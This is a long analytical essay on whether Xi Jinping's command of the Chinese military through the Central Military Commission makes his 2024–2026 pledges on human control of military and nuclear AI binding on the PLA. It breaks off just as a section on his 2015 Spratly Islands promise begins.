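# Does Xi Jinping's command of the Chinese military make his AI commitments binding on the PLA?

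## How Xi Jinping commands the PLA, and why people disagree about what follows

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of China. Its four services are the army, the navy, the air force and the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. Including some smaller support forces, it has about two million people on active duty. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state, as the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Updated National Defense Law* points out. Xi Jinping commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which he chairs. He is also general secretary of the Party and president of the state.

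Since 2024 Xi has made several pledges about artificial intelligence (AI), one of them about nuclear weapons. A pledge here is a leader's public or diplomatic statement about what his country will or will not do. Soldiers act on orders that come down the chain of command, and a pledge may or may not lead to one. Some people expect Xi's pledges to reach the PLA more directly than an American president's reach the Pentagon, because so little stands between Xi and his generals. Others reply that Xi knows about the PLA mostly what the PLA tells him, so he can give an order and never learn what happened to it. The two camps largely agree on how the system is formally organized.

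### The chain of command

China formally has two Central Military Commissions with the same members, and Xi is the only civilian among them. The Party's Central Committee picks one right after each five-yearly Party congress, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, picks the other at its first meeting afterwards, as the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains. The legislature votes four to six months after the Party has chosen. Exovera's *PLA as Organization v3.0* (2024), a report on a conference of PLA specialists, calls this second election largely performative.

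Below the CMC, the chain of command divides between the theatre commands and the services. Under the arrangement Xi set out in November 2015, the CMC manages the whole military, five theatre commands (Eastern, Southern, Western, Northern and Central) each run operations in their part of China, and the services build and administer the forces that the theatres use. A destroyer in the East China Sea therefore gets its training and upkeep from the navy and its missions from the Eastern Theatre Command. In practice the split is less clear, and the naval specialist at the Exovera conference listed the relations among navy headquarters, the theatres and the CMC as unclear and liable to change. The division matters for AI because a promise about what a weapon can do would have to reach the people who design and buy it, while a promise about how to use the weapon would have to reach the theatres.

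The Ministry of National Defense, where foreigners often look for command of the PLA, does not command it. The ministry has no forces of its own, so a defence minister who makes a promise to a foreign official cannot order the PLA to keep it. Some specialists call the ministry a shell. It represents the PLA to other militaries, the Chinese government and the public. The specialist who studied it for the conference could find no Chinese government website that described its structure or the minister's job. Dong Jun, the minister in 2024, did not have a seat on the CMC at the time. A CMC body, the Office for International Military Cooperation, does much of the work with foreigners (attachés, visiting delegations, the monthly press conference). The specialist concluded that the ministry's function is to insulate the PLA from foreign and domestic interference.

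Similarly, Xi's job as president does not give him command of the military. Under Article 81 of the state constitution, in the English text on the website of the state newspaper China Daily, the president conducts affairs of state and receives foreign envoys. Article 89 gives the State Council, China's cabinet, the task of concluding agreements with other countries. Neither article confers command over troops. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) gives unified command to the CMC, while the State Council handles defence spending and economic mobilisation and shares conscription with the CMC. Xi makes pledges to visiting heads of state as president, but he has to act as chairman of the CMC to turn them into military orders. Much of the optimism about his pledges rests on the fact that he holds both offices.

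### The chairman responsibility system

Under the chairman responsibility system, the CMC's chairman has the final decision on all military matters, and the other members answer to him. The system has been in the state constitution since 1982, as one sentence of Article 93.

By contrast, the Party constitution, in the version on the website of China Daily (2023), requires committees to settle major issues by discussion and vote, and Article 17 forbids any member, whatever his position, to decide such an issue alone. Chien-wen Kou (2017), in *Xi Jinping in Command*, contrasts collective leadership in Party committees at every level with the single head of the CMC. That difference now seems smaller than it was. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) found that Party media had begun to praise "decision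 by one authority", which had been a term of criticism.

For much of its history, the rule bore little relation to how the PLA was run. It worked under Deng Xiaoping, a civilian with a war record. His successors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, had no war record and relied on the CMC's vice-chairmen, career officers who ran the PLA from day to day. Under Hu these were Guo Boxiong, who oversaw command and force-building, and Xu Caihou, who oversaw political work and appointments. Both took bribes for promotions. Kou concludes that together they made Hu "a mere figurehead". Jiang also kept the CMC chairmanship until 2004, two years after Hu became Party leader.

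Xi's revival of the chairman responsibility system began in the military press, which started writing about it in October 2014. The phrase soon appeared in more than a hundred articles on political work. In *The Yuan Stops Here*, a short study from 2015, James Mulvenon noted that the articles contrasted it with a "vice-chairman responsibility system" under Jiang and Hu. He also noted that they discussed loyalty and Party control, but not wartime command, planning or promotions.

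In October 2017 a Party congress wrote the system into the Party constitution, and within weeks the CMC issued a formal "Opinion" on how the armed forces should carry it out. The state constitution already had the rule, but Holly Snape explains in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, an essay of early 2026, that this left a gap between the Party's choice of a chairman in autumn and the legislature's vote in spring. During those months, the chairman of the state's commission had the final say, while the Party constitution mentioned no such power for the chairman of the Party's commission. If the two had been different men in a crisis, officers could have argued about whom to obey. Article 16 of the 2020 defence law, published by China Justice Observer as *Law of China on National Defense*, restates the rule.

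The CMC's Work Rules set out what the chairman controls. They are not public, and Snape reconstructs them from an article in a Chinese leadership journal. Under the rules, the chairman must approve troop operations and the appointment and removal of senior officers. He must review and sign every document issued in the CMC's name, and he approves the agendas of its executive and expanded meetings. A vice-chairman needs his signature to leave Beijing to inspect troops. He reportedly also decides on the development of major weapons and on important military exchanges with foreigners. If so, a large AI weapons programme and a military dialogue about AI would both need Xi's personal approval.

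A document signed in Beijing still has to affect what units do in the field. A 2014 CMC document set out three mechanisms for this, which Snape describes. Under the oldest, requesting instructions and reporting, a Party organisation inside a military unit asks a designated higher one what to do on a major matter, waits for the answer, and then reports back on how it carried the answer out. The second is a system of checks, in which inspectors review compliance and supervise corrections. In 2018 the CMC sent out six teams solely to inspect how units were implementing the chairman responsibility system, and failure to comply is now an offence. The third, called "information services", is essentially an instruction to widen the reporting channels and verify the information that comes through them. Snape adds in a note that constant requests can also clog the system.

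Snape says outsiders may not know whether the system works as intended. The Party does treat it as more than a slogan when it wants grounds to accuse someone. In January 2026, the PLA's newspaper accused two top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, of "seriously trampling on and harming" the system.

### The reform of 2015–16

Until 2016 the CMC commanded the troops through four general departments, for staff, politics, logistics and armaments, whose chiefs sat on the commission. Seven military regions came below the departments. Kou writes that the departments had substantial autonomy and that the commission lacked adequate means of supervising them. An order from the chairman had to pass through a department, and Snape quotes two American specialists who judged that the senior officers there were "not always responsive to orders from the center".

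Xi took this apart in about a month. On 11 January 2016 the CMC reorganised the four departments into fifteen smaller bodies under its own direct command, and on 1 February the five theatre commands replaced the seven regions. Half the staff of the old departments left the military altogether. The fifteen consist of:

- a General Office
- six departments, for joint staff work, political work, logistics, equipment, training and mobilisation
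- three commissions, for discipline inspection, politics and law, and science and technology
- five lesser offices, for strategic planning, reform, international military cooperation, audit and administration

A sixteenth body, the joint operations command centre, was once under the Joint Staff Department but now reports directly to the CMC. Xi took the title of its commander-in-chief in April 2016 and visited it in combat uniform.

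The General Office comes first in the official order of precedence. Nearly every regulation, notice and policy paper goes up to the chairman through it, and his decisions come down the same way. In 2018 Xi made Zhong Shaojun, a civilian aide who had followed him to Beijing, its director. If an AI pledge ever became a written order, it would very likely have gone through the director's office.

The other change that bears on pledges is that the reform put discipline inspectors, auditors, military courts and military prosecutors under the CMC. They had all worked under the old political or logistics departments, so they answered to organisations they might need to investigate. Xi had given his reason for the change in a speech to the armed forces. He said that inspection teams from above, or complaints from the ranks, had exposed most corrupt officers, while the Party committees that sat alongside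 those officers had found "almost no problems". In a 2024 working paper, *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, Jaehwan Lim interprets the new inspectorate partly as a second source of information for Xi that bypasses the commanders.

In 2017 Xi also cut the commission from eleven members to seven, and the heads of the navy, air force and missile force lost their seats. Lim thinks the commission had been turning into an ordinary committee, with each member in charge of his own field, and that Xi stopped this.

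### The case for a direct line

The argument for expecting Xi's pledges to bind the PLA is that he commands the troops himself and needs nobody's vote to turn a pledge into an order. The legislature elects the CMC's chairman and can in theory remove him, and its standing committee has a formal duty to oversee the CMC. But the constitution lets legislators put questions only to the State Council and its ministries. It also requires the State Council to report to the legislature on its work, while the CMC's chairman is only "responsible" to the legislature and has no duty to report. No independent court can stop him either, given where the military courts now sit. And a pledge, unlike a treaty, doesn't need ratification by the legislature's standing committee.

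Little is left inside the PLA to slow Xi down. The general departments are gone, and he has placed his own people in senior posts. Kou counted 249 postings at deputy regional level in the careers of 175 serving generals, and more than half were made between October 2012, just before Xi took over, and August 2015. Xi has also shown that he will punish officers, with sixty senior members of the military and the armed police losing their posts in corruption or discipline cases between November 2012 and March 2016. On this account, Xi could make a pledge at a summit and order the PLA to carry it out almost immediately.

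The PLA's own newspaper holds this view without reservation. A January 2015 commentary promised that under the chairman responsibility system the troops would carry out the chairman's intent accurately and in good time. Snape's evidence is worth more because, unlike the newspaper, she has no stake in saying so. She finds that the reforms appear to have given Xi "a more direct channel to issue commands". Kou also writes that Xi has more ways to monitor officers than any recent predecessor had. Neither of them is writing about AI or promises to foreigners, and even if officers obey Xi, concluding that he will keep a promise requires the further assumption that he wants to keep it. He can issue an order overnight and withdraw it the following week without having to tell a legislature or court.

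Kou argues in an aside that firm control over the PLA could weaken China's bargaining position in a dispute, because a leader whose generals all obey him can no longer hint that the hawks might get out of control. This helps the optimists, perhaps more than Kou intended. Such a leader would also struggle to blame the hawks for a broken pledge, so a breach would be more damaging if it were discovered.

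### The case that authority is not knowledge

The sceptics' argument borrows from economics the idea of a principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone to carry out your wishes when he knows more than you do and wants different things. Kou explains that once a principal has delegated a task, the agent knows his own intentions and the quality of his work better than the principal can. If the agent also has interests of his own, he has both the motive and the opportunity to depart from his instructions.

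Kou's article applies agency theory to the Party and the PLA. Jiang, Hu and Xi all became chairman without a record of command, and all their subordinates were professionals. Xi's time as a uniformed aide to a defence minister in the 1970s, which official biographies emphasise, seems unlikely to help him judge what a missile brigade reports about its software. Agency theory offers a principal three remedies: choosing agents carefully, monitoring them and punishing them. Kou shows Xi using all three but is cautious about the result. Xi lacks the military experience, time and energy to do without the advice of trusted senior officers, so the problem "may reoccur in a new form". Kou also worries that Xi has taken personal charge of so many fields that he will neglect some of them. A rule about how the PLA tests its AI seems likely to be neglected.

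Lim is the more thorough sceptic. He separates two problems civilian leaders face with an army, which are how much power to delegate to it and how to monitor its use of that power. In Lim's view, Xi has dealt with the first by telling the PLA to drop its sidelines and prepare for war. Lim finds little progress on the second. The political commissars, who outsiders often assume monitor each unit for the Party, are career soldiers. The military investigates its own corruption cases in secret, and journalists have far less access to it than they sometimes have to civilian agencies. Some of the few civilian connections have disappeared under Xi. Local Party secretaries no longer serve as first commissars of reserve units, and civilian leaders stopped joining Xi on his visits to the troops after 2015.

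Another difficulty, peculiar to armies, is that even an honest observer can't easily tell how good one is. No exercise reliably reproduces combat, and the PLA has not fought a war for a long time. Xi has complained about this himself.

Lim's main distinction is between measures that change the Party's control over the military and measures that only sound as if they do. He puts the chairman responsibility system in the latter group and calls it "largely a rhetorical move". Party leaders bring it up, he says, when they sense a challenge from within. The chairman had the final say before 2014 and still does. But he has no one outside the armed forces who can tell him whether his generals are being honest with him, and the scandals among officers whom Xi picked himself suggest to Lim that central control alone doesn't solve that problem.

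Snape would not accept the word "rhetorical". She counts dozens of documents, inspection tours and reporting rules, and thinks they change how decisions are made and enforced even if they don't work as designed. But she is asking whether decisions and reports now follow shorter, better-defined routes, which on paper they do, while Lim is asking whether any outsider can see inside the system, which pretty clearly none can. Snape's evidence is more relevant to whether Xi could turn a pledge into an order, and it is fairly strong. Whether a unit would then carry out the order, and whether Xi would hear about it if the unit did nothing, depend on the oversight that Lim finds missing.

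Most of the evidence for Xi's grip on the military comes from media that the Party controls. In *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman Responsibility*, an article on the 2017 Party congress, Mulvenon wonders whether observers are "too influenced by the press releases", a doubt that applies to everyone in this debate. His best detail about daily practice is one well-connected observer's report that Xi goes to the CMC building at least twice a week. Mulvenon also quotes a CMC circular of November 2017 that told the army to follow Xi's command, answer to his order and "never worry him". The last phrase probably means only "be dependable", but officers who take it literally have a reason to withhold bad news.

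Lim concedes that officers, unlike employees who would rather not work at all, want China to be secure, as Xi does, and tend to differ with him over the means and the cost. Most orders give them little reason to resist. A pledge of restraint on AI is a harder case, because it would require them to give up something that might help them win. Xi has repeatedly told them to judge every activity by whether it makes them readier to fight, so an officer could evade an order to show restraint and still think himself loyal.

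### What it would mean for a pledge to bind

In law a promise binds when a court will enforce it, and no court is going to enforce anything against the CMC. The word needs a more practical meaning here. A pledge binds the PLA to the extent that the answer to each of four questions is yes:

1. Did the pledge cover the military?
2. Did it become an order?
3. Did units comply?
4. Could anyone tell?

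A pledge can fail at any one of these. It can fail at the first if the leader speaks for "China" or "the government" in words that leave out the armed forces or make their inclusion debatable. Xi's authority over the PLA doesn't help in that case, since he hasn't promised anything on its behalf.

The second is where the direct line of command should matter most. It is also hard to observe, because the CMC doesn't routinely publish its orders and outsiders usually have to infer them from what the PLA does. This can mislead them, because units may act as the pledge would require for their own reasons, without an order, or may disregard an order they have received.

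The third question, compliance, is also a matter of degree. A unit can obey an order at first and return to its old practices once the inspectors leave, or it can follow the order's wording while evading its purpose.

The fourth question has two versions, one for Xi and one for foreign governments, because they have access to different information. Inspectors from Beijing can enter a missile base and demand its records, whereas the US government relies on satellites, intercepted messages and what the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman chooses to disclose each month.

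## The AI pledges of 2024 and 2026

Xi has made commitments on AI in meetings with Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, and with Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen two months later. Most of what outsiders know about these commitments comes from readouts, the summaries of a meeting that each government writes and publishes separately. Either government can leave out whatever it finds awkward, so a commitment that appears in both readouts counts for much more than one that only the Americans report. Xi would find it hard to disown a sentence that his own state news agency had published, and PLA officers can read it too.

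### Lima: human control of nuclear weapons

According to the White House readout of their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently and responsibly. China's foreign ministry included the nuclear commitment in its own readout.

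That commitment clearly covers the military, because all of China's nuclear weapons belong to the PLA. No later AI pledge is as clear on this point in both governments' texts. The sentence about prudence also covers the PLA, but it probably constrains little, because the managers of a weapons programme are unlikely to call their own programme imprudent.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters the same day (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He said the two countries had never made this statement before and described it as a basic principle from which they could start to reduce nuclear risk. He avoided promising that anything would follow. Asked how imminent the danger was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to an AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with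 advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in this area.

Two months earlier, China had refused to sign a declaration at an international summit on military AI in Seoul. A reporter described the declaration to Sullivan as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the next summit in the series, in Spain in February 2026.

### Why the nuclear pledge is a weak test

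Nobody in the PLA below the top leadership had the authority to launch a nuclear weapon before Lima, so the pledge took no authority away from anyone. According to China's 2006 defence white paper, the CMC directly commands the nuclear forces. Troop operations need Xi's approval as chairman, and a nuclear strike certainly would too. Outside specialists generally assume that the decision would also involve the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. For decades the PLA also stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, so a launch required several steps that personnel could not take without instructions.

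Giving an AI system the power to launch would therefore take that power away from Xi, which would be one of the most serious possible breaches of the chairman responsibility system. Xi and his generals had strong reasons to forbid this even without an American request.

This matters because of the principal-agent problem. A pledge tests Xi's control over the PLA only if officers want to do what it forbids. If a missile brigade commander never wanted a computer to make the decision, and would probably be blamed if it chose badly, his compliance is weak evidence of whether he would obey an order he disliked. The same applies to the American side, where Sullivan saw no imminent danger either.

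PLA theorists also favour human direction of AI. Their stock formula for the division of labour in future wars translates roughly as "people lead, machines fight". The defence ministry has taken the same position in public. On 24 September 2026, while Xi was in Washington, a journalist asked its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about reports that US forces were using AI widely in their operations. Jiang answered that people should direct the military use of AI and that weapons should always remain under human control, within international rules (Sina Finance, *Military Use of AI Should Be Led by People*, 2026). He had an obvious interest in making the Americans look reckless, but the ministry was already publicly committed to human control of all weapons, not only nuclear ones, two months before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

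The PLA also has a political reason to keep people in command. It answers to the Party, which cannot supervise a weapon that makes its own decisions through a Party cell, as it does with soldiers. But PLA writers disagree about this. Some expect combat to become too fast for people to follow, and a force that believes this will be tempted to let machines make more decisions, at least against incoming missiles and drones.

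The Lima pledge is also narrow. It covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, but AI could strongly influence that decision without making it. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports, with high confidence, that two hundred missiles are on their way. Xi might then have a few minutes to decide. A human would still make the decision, as the pledge requires, but he would be relying on the system's output. This scenario has practical relevance because the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a PLA effort to be able to launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack, before the first warhead lands. An order addressing this risk would have to set standards for the software in early-warning centres, and neither leader promised any.

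Foreign governments would struggle to verify even the narrow version. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command post. Without a spy or a defector, the US government could not tell whether the PLA had received an order after Lima or had never heard of the pledge.

### Washington: an AI dialogue and an incident channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his first meeting with Xi that year, the two sides put no AI pledge in writing. Neither government's readout explicitly mentioned technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Trump Wraps China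 Visit*. Such a protocol would deal with criminals and terrorists and would not restrict either country's military.

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced more results, which China published as a numbered list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In the seventh item, the two countries establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published a fact sheet with the same two AI commitments, so this time the two governments' accounts match on substance.

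Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. He added that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Whether the channel concerns the PLA depends on how an AI incident is defined. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. On that definition, a naval drone whose software picked out the wrong ship might well qualify. The PLA would then have to tell a civilian office in Beijing about its own accident quickly enough for that office to warn Washington. If the channel covers only hacking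 with commercial models or a company's agents getting out of control, the PLA can ignore it.

In September, the two governments agreed to talk, but neither promised to refrain from anything. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that such dialogue must not be allowed to drift toward global governance. China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

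The two accounts of the Shenzhen summit do differ over one term. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. When a journalist asked about this on 26 September, within a day of the summit, China's foreign ministry replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (Zhao, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Answers a Question on Artificial Intelligence*). The reply politely avoided confirming that China had agreed to the name, and Xinhua was still writing "AI" in November.

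### The militaries' separate memorandum

After its eight numbered items, the Chinese list has an unnumbered paragraph about the two militaries. They agreed to finish a memorandum quickly on how to prevent crises and communicate during them, and to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen in China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced the faster work on crisis communication. The list keeps AI separate from military matters, with no mention of AI in this paragraph or of the militaries in the item on AI.

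The PLA responded publicly to the memorandum. During the visit, Xi had said that the two militaries should keep up regular dialogue and improve their mechanism for crisis communication. Asked about this on 10 October, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, the spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, said that the Chinese military was willing to work with the Americans to carry out the leaders' consensus (*Willing to Work with the US to Carry Out the Two Presidents' Consensus*, 2026). Chen called diplomacy between heads of state the guide for relations between the two armed forces.

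On 2 and 3 November, Chinese and US officers and officials met in Washington for the fourth session of a working group on crisis communication, part of the military contacts that the two countries had resumed after 2023. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Chen Xi said afterwards that the subjects had included how to carry out the two presidents' consensus, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026).

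Xi's direct command of the PLA seems to have worked here as the optimists would expect. The military publicly took up his statement to a foreign president within about two weeks, and a PLA officer was discussing it in Washington about three weeks after that. But the group meets every year and might have met in November anyway. The memorandum was also making slow progress in the middle of the month. *The US and China Prepare a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026) cites a report in the *South China Morning Post* that attributed this to disagreements inside the American administration. If that is right, the delay came from the side with the supposedly weaker line of command.

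A memorandum on crisis communication also requires very little of the PLA. It would have to answer the telephone in a crisis, but not give up any weapons or change how they work. The episode does show that the defence ministry can say publicly that the PLA will act on something Xi has told an American president. The ministry has said nothing comparable about AI.

### Who negotiates about AI

The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. On 20 September 2026, three days before the state visit began, a Chinese delegation under Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Most of the agenda was economic, but the last line of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the sides also "held dialogues on AI-related issues". Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue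 between the two countries under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A ministry spokesman briefed journalists on it together with tariff reductions.

He Lifeng is a powerful vice-premier, but his authority is over the economy, and he cannot give orders to the PLA. If he agreed with Bessent that Chinese weapons must have a particular safeguard, he would have to take the matter to Xi. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, cannot give orders to the Pentagon either. Yet the clearest public statement of an agreement about AI in war comes from Bessent, who had been negotiating with He Lifeng, a trade negotiator.

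No PLA officer appears among the participants whom the two governments named in September, and neither side seems to have published a list for the exchange due in November. Delegations usually include more people than are announced, so an officer could have attended in New York without being named. Xi could also have consulted the CMC beforehand without sending anyone. The absence of a named officer therefore doesn't prove that the PLA had no say. But if no officer attended, those who would have to carry out an AI commitment may have first heard of it from the news, and nobody in the room could have told Bessent whether it was technically feasible for PLA systems.

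The two countries have had little success in bringing their defence chiefs together either. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, travelled to Beijing with Trump in May and was seen talking to Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister, at the state banquet, but the two apparently held no separate meeting. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* says the probable reason is that Washington has long avoided treating the Chinese minister as its secretary's counterpart, which makes sense because he does not command the PLA. Dong was also absent when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, so the leaders reached any military understanding there without him. He was on a trip to Italy and Britain from the 15th to the 21st, according to China's Ministry of National Defense's *Transcript of the Defence Ministry's November 2026 Press Conference*.

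### Shenzhen: two accounts of one conversation

Bessent previewed the Shenzhen meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report that ChinaTechNews republished from the *Straits Times*. In context, he was speaking about AI in general, and he said nothing about weapons.

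Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which does not mention the military. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence comes between one about drugs, illegal migration and online fraud and one about Taiwan.

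The American account came a day later, when Bessent gave an interview to CNBC. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of it, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is super intelligence). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

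These are three different promises. The first applies to any military decision, even a patrol drone's choice of which way to turn. The second is limited to major actions but would apply for as long as the action lasts. The third covers only the launch. If a Chinese general ordered an attack on an island and sent five hundred drones that found and hit their own targets for six hours without human input, the third promise would allow it, because a human launched the operation. The second would very likely forbid it. Under the first, it would depend on what counts as a human being "involved", and whether a general's approval of the drones' software a year earlier would be enough.

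The person who announced the rule described its scope in three different ways in one interview, so officers can't be expected to follow it. To turn it into an order, the CMC would have to choose one version and define "major" and "involved". A nuclear strike is a major operation by any definition, so all three versions would include the Lima pledge. They would add to it only in conventional war, where officers have more reason to want machines that act alone.

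The two countries' accounts differ even more. In the Chinese readout, Xi recommends what both countries should do about AI. Xinhua reports an agreement elsewhere in the same text, to map out an action plan for the relationship, so its editors chose not to use that word for AI. The readout contains no instruction to PLA officers.

Xi's statement that AI must "always" remain under human control can reasonably be read to include missiles and drones, and so to cover the PLA without naming it. That reading agrees with what Jiang Bin, speaking for the defence ministry, had said in September. But the government could reject it as soon as it became inconvenient, by explaining that Xi was discussing the safety of commercial models. Governments name the military in a pledge to rule this out, as Biden and Xi did in Lima.

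Bessent probably did not make up his account. What he described is close to China's declared position, so Xi could easily have agreed with it. But the Americans had already announced an agreement with Xi on the name of the technology, a much easier subject, and the Chinese side would not confirm it. Most likely, the two men exchanged general remarks about human control, weapons came up, and Bessent reported the conversation as firmer than it was. China may also not want to publish anything that looks like an agreement with the United States to limit the PLA.

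No confirmation has come since. The White House doesn't seem to have issued a written version of the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese defence ministry held its monthly press conference on 26 November, a week after the summit. Wang's (2026) summary for Xinhua, *Defence Ministry Spokesman Answers Questions on Recent Military Matters*, has items on India, Taiwan, Japan's submarines, American fighter jets on Okinawa and a congress of military doctors, but none on AI. Perhaps no journalist raised the subject, but the ministry can also raise subjects itself. It opened that afternoon with three announcements, about a seminar, a naval disaster-relief exercise and a peacekeeping exercise in Brunei.

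For now, only the Americans say that the Shenzhen pledge covers the military. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. China could remove the doubt by using the word "military" in its readout of that meeting.

### Looking for an order

No order to the PLA to carry out any of these pledges seems to be public, and the defence ministry's statements from the autumn of 2026 contain none. In October, Chen Xi promised that the PLA would help carry out the leaders' consensus, but he was answering a question about dialogue and crisis communication. The PLA's English-language news site reprinted Xinhua's list of the Washington results, unchanged, within a minute of the original. However, the site is for foreigners, and reprinting a state news agency's report is a minimal step that gives soldiers no instructions.

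The PLA has publicized a lecture tour to pass Xi's wishes on Party discipline down the ranks, but nobody has described one on human control of AI. At the press conference on 26 November, Chen Xi said teams of lecturers were touring the whole military to explain the decisions of a recent Party plenum on discipline within the Party. They gave talks, answered questions and held discussions so that officers and soldiers would study what Xi had said there.

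This is not good evidence that no order exists. The CMC keeps even its own Work Rules secret, and any instruction on nuclear command that it sent the Rocket Force after Lima would be among the most closely held documents in China. Publishing an order would also give other countries a standard by which to judge the PLA, so the CMC might keep even a sincere one private. The Shenzhen understanding was little more than two weeks old in early December, and the CMC would need longer than that to write a regulation on autonomous weapons.

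Xi may also not have needed to issue an order. If existing rules already reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the top leadership, he could have affirmed human control in Lima without changing them. The pledge would then describe what the PLA was already doing. American officials might be content with that, but it would give them no evidence of how the PLA responds when Xi makes a promise that requires its officers to change their practices.

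A real order on conventional weapons would be harder to hide completely because many people would have to work with it. It would have to reach the CMC's Equipment Development Department and the companies that build drones, and it might then appear in technical standards, training manuals or the procurement tenders that PLA units publish. A tender requiring that a person approve each drone strike would be better evidence than another statement from a spokesman. It wouldn't show that Xi's pledge caused the requirement, since PLA engineers may want human approval for other reasons, such as distrust of the software.

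### Xi's instruction of July 2026

Less than two months before he went to Washington, Xi sent another message about AI, this time explicitly to the PLA. On 30 July 2026, ahead of the PLA's anniversary, he addressed a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading committee. He told the armed forces to "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to PTI's *Enhance use of AI to develop 'intelligent military'* (2026). The instruction is part of what the PLA calls intelligentization, its long-running effort to build AI into its weapons, planning and command.

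Xi also repeated his usual standard, that modernisation should be judged by combat capability, and reminded officers of the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027. That standard and deadline are much more useful to an officer planning his career than an assurance Xi gave a foreign president, especially when the Chinese account of the assurance leaves Xi out.

The two messages are compatible in principle. The PLA can buy many drones and keep a person in charge of each one. In the same speech, Xi asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions and better supervision of major projects. Both would help catch AI that doesn't work, and such weaknesses are common enough in PLA projects. A commander who took all this seriously might end up with more AI and better control over it.

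The two aims can compete. A drone that can't fire without a person's approval needs a radio link to that person. In a war over Taiwan both sides would jam radio links, and a drone that has lost its link can return to base, circle until it runs out of fuel, or continue its mission without human control, which wins more battles. Similarly, a headquarters that lets software assign targets will act faster than one where a colonel checks each assignment. An engineer who builds in the check has to justify the lost time to superiors whom Xi has told to judge everything by combat capability.

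Xi could settle the matter, since both messages are his. As chairman, he could issue an order saying which decisions a machine may never make, and accept the loss of speed. A US president who wanted the same limits would also have to order them, so the differences between the two systems matter only once Xi decides to give such an order. In July he publicly told the PLA, in its own vocabulary, to use more AI. Anyone who expects his words to travel quickly down the chain of command should expect the same of this instruction.

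## Two promises of September 2015: the South China Sea and commercial hacking

It is too early to know how the AI pledges will turn out, but two promises Xi made beside Barack Obama are eleven years old and can now be judged. On 25 September 2015, in the White House Rose Garden, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands. The two presidents also announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Xi already chaired the CMC, and both promises concerned things the PLA was doing at the time. Within three years China had three large military bases in the Spratlys. The PLA's commercial hacking fell steeply, but the fall had begun more than a year before the promise.

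### What Xi said about the Spratlys

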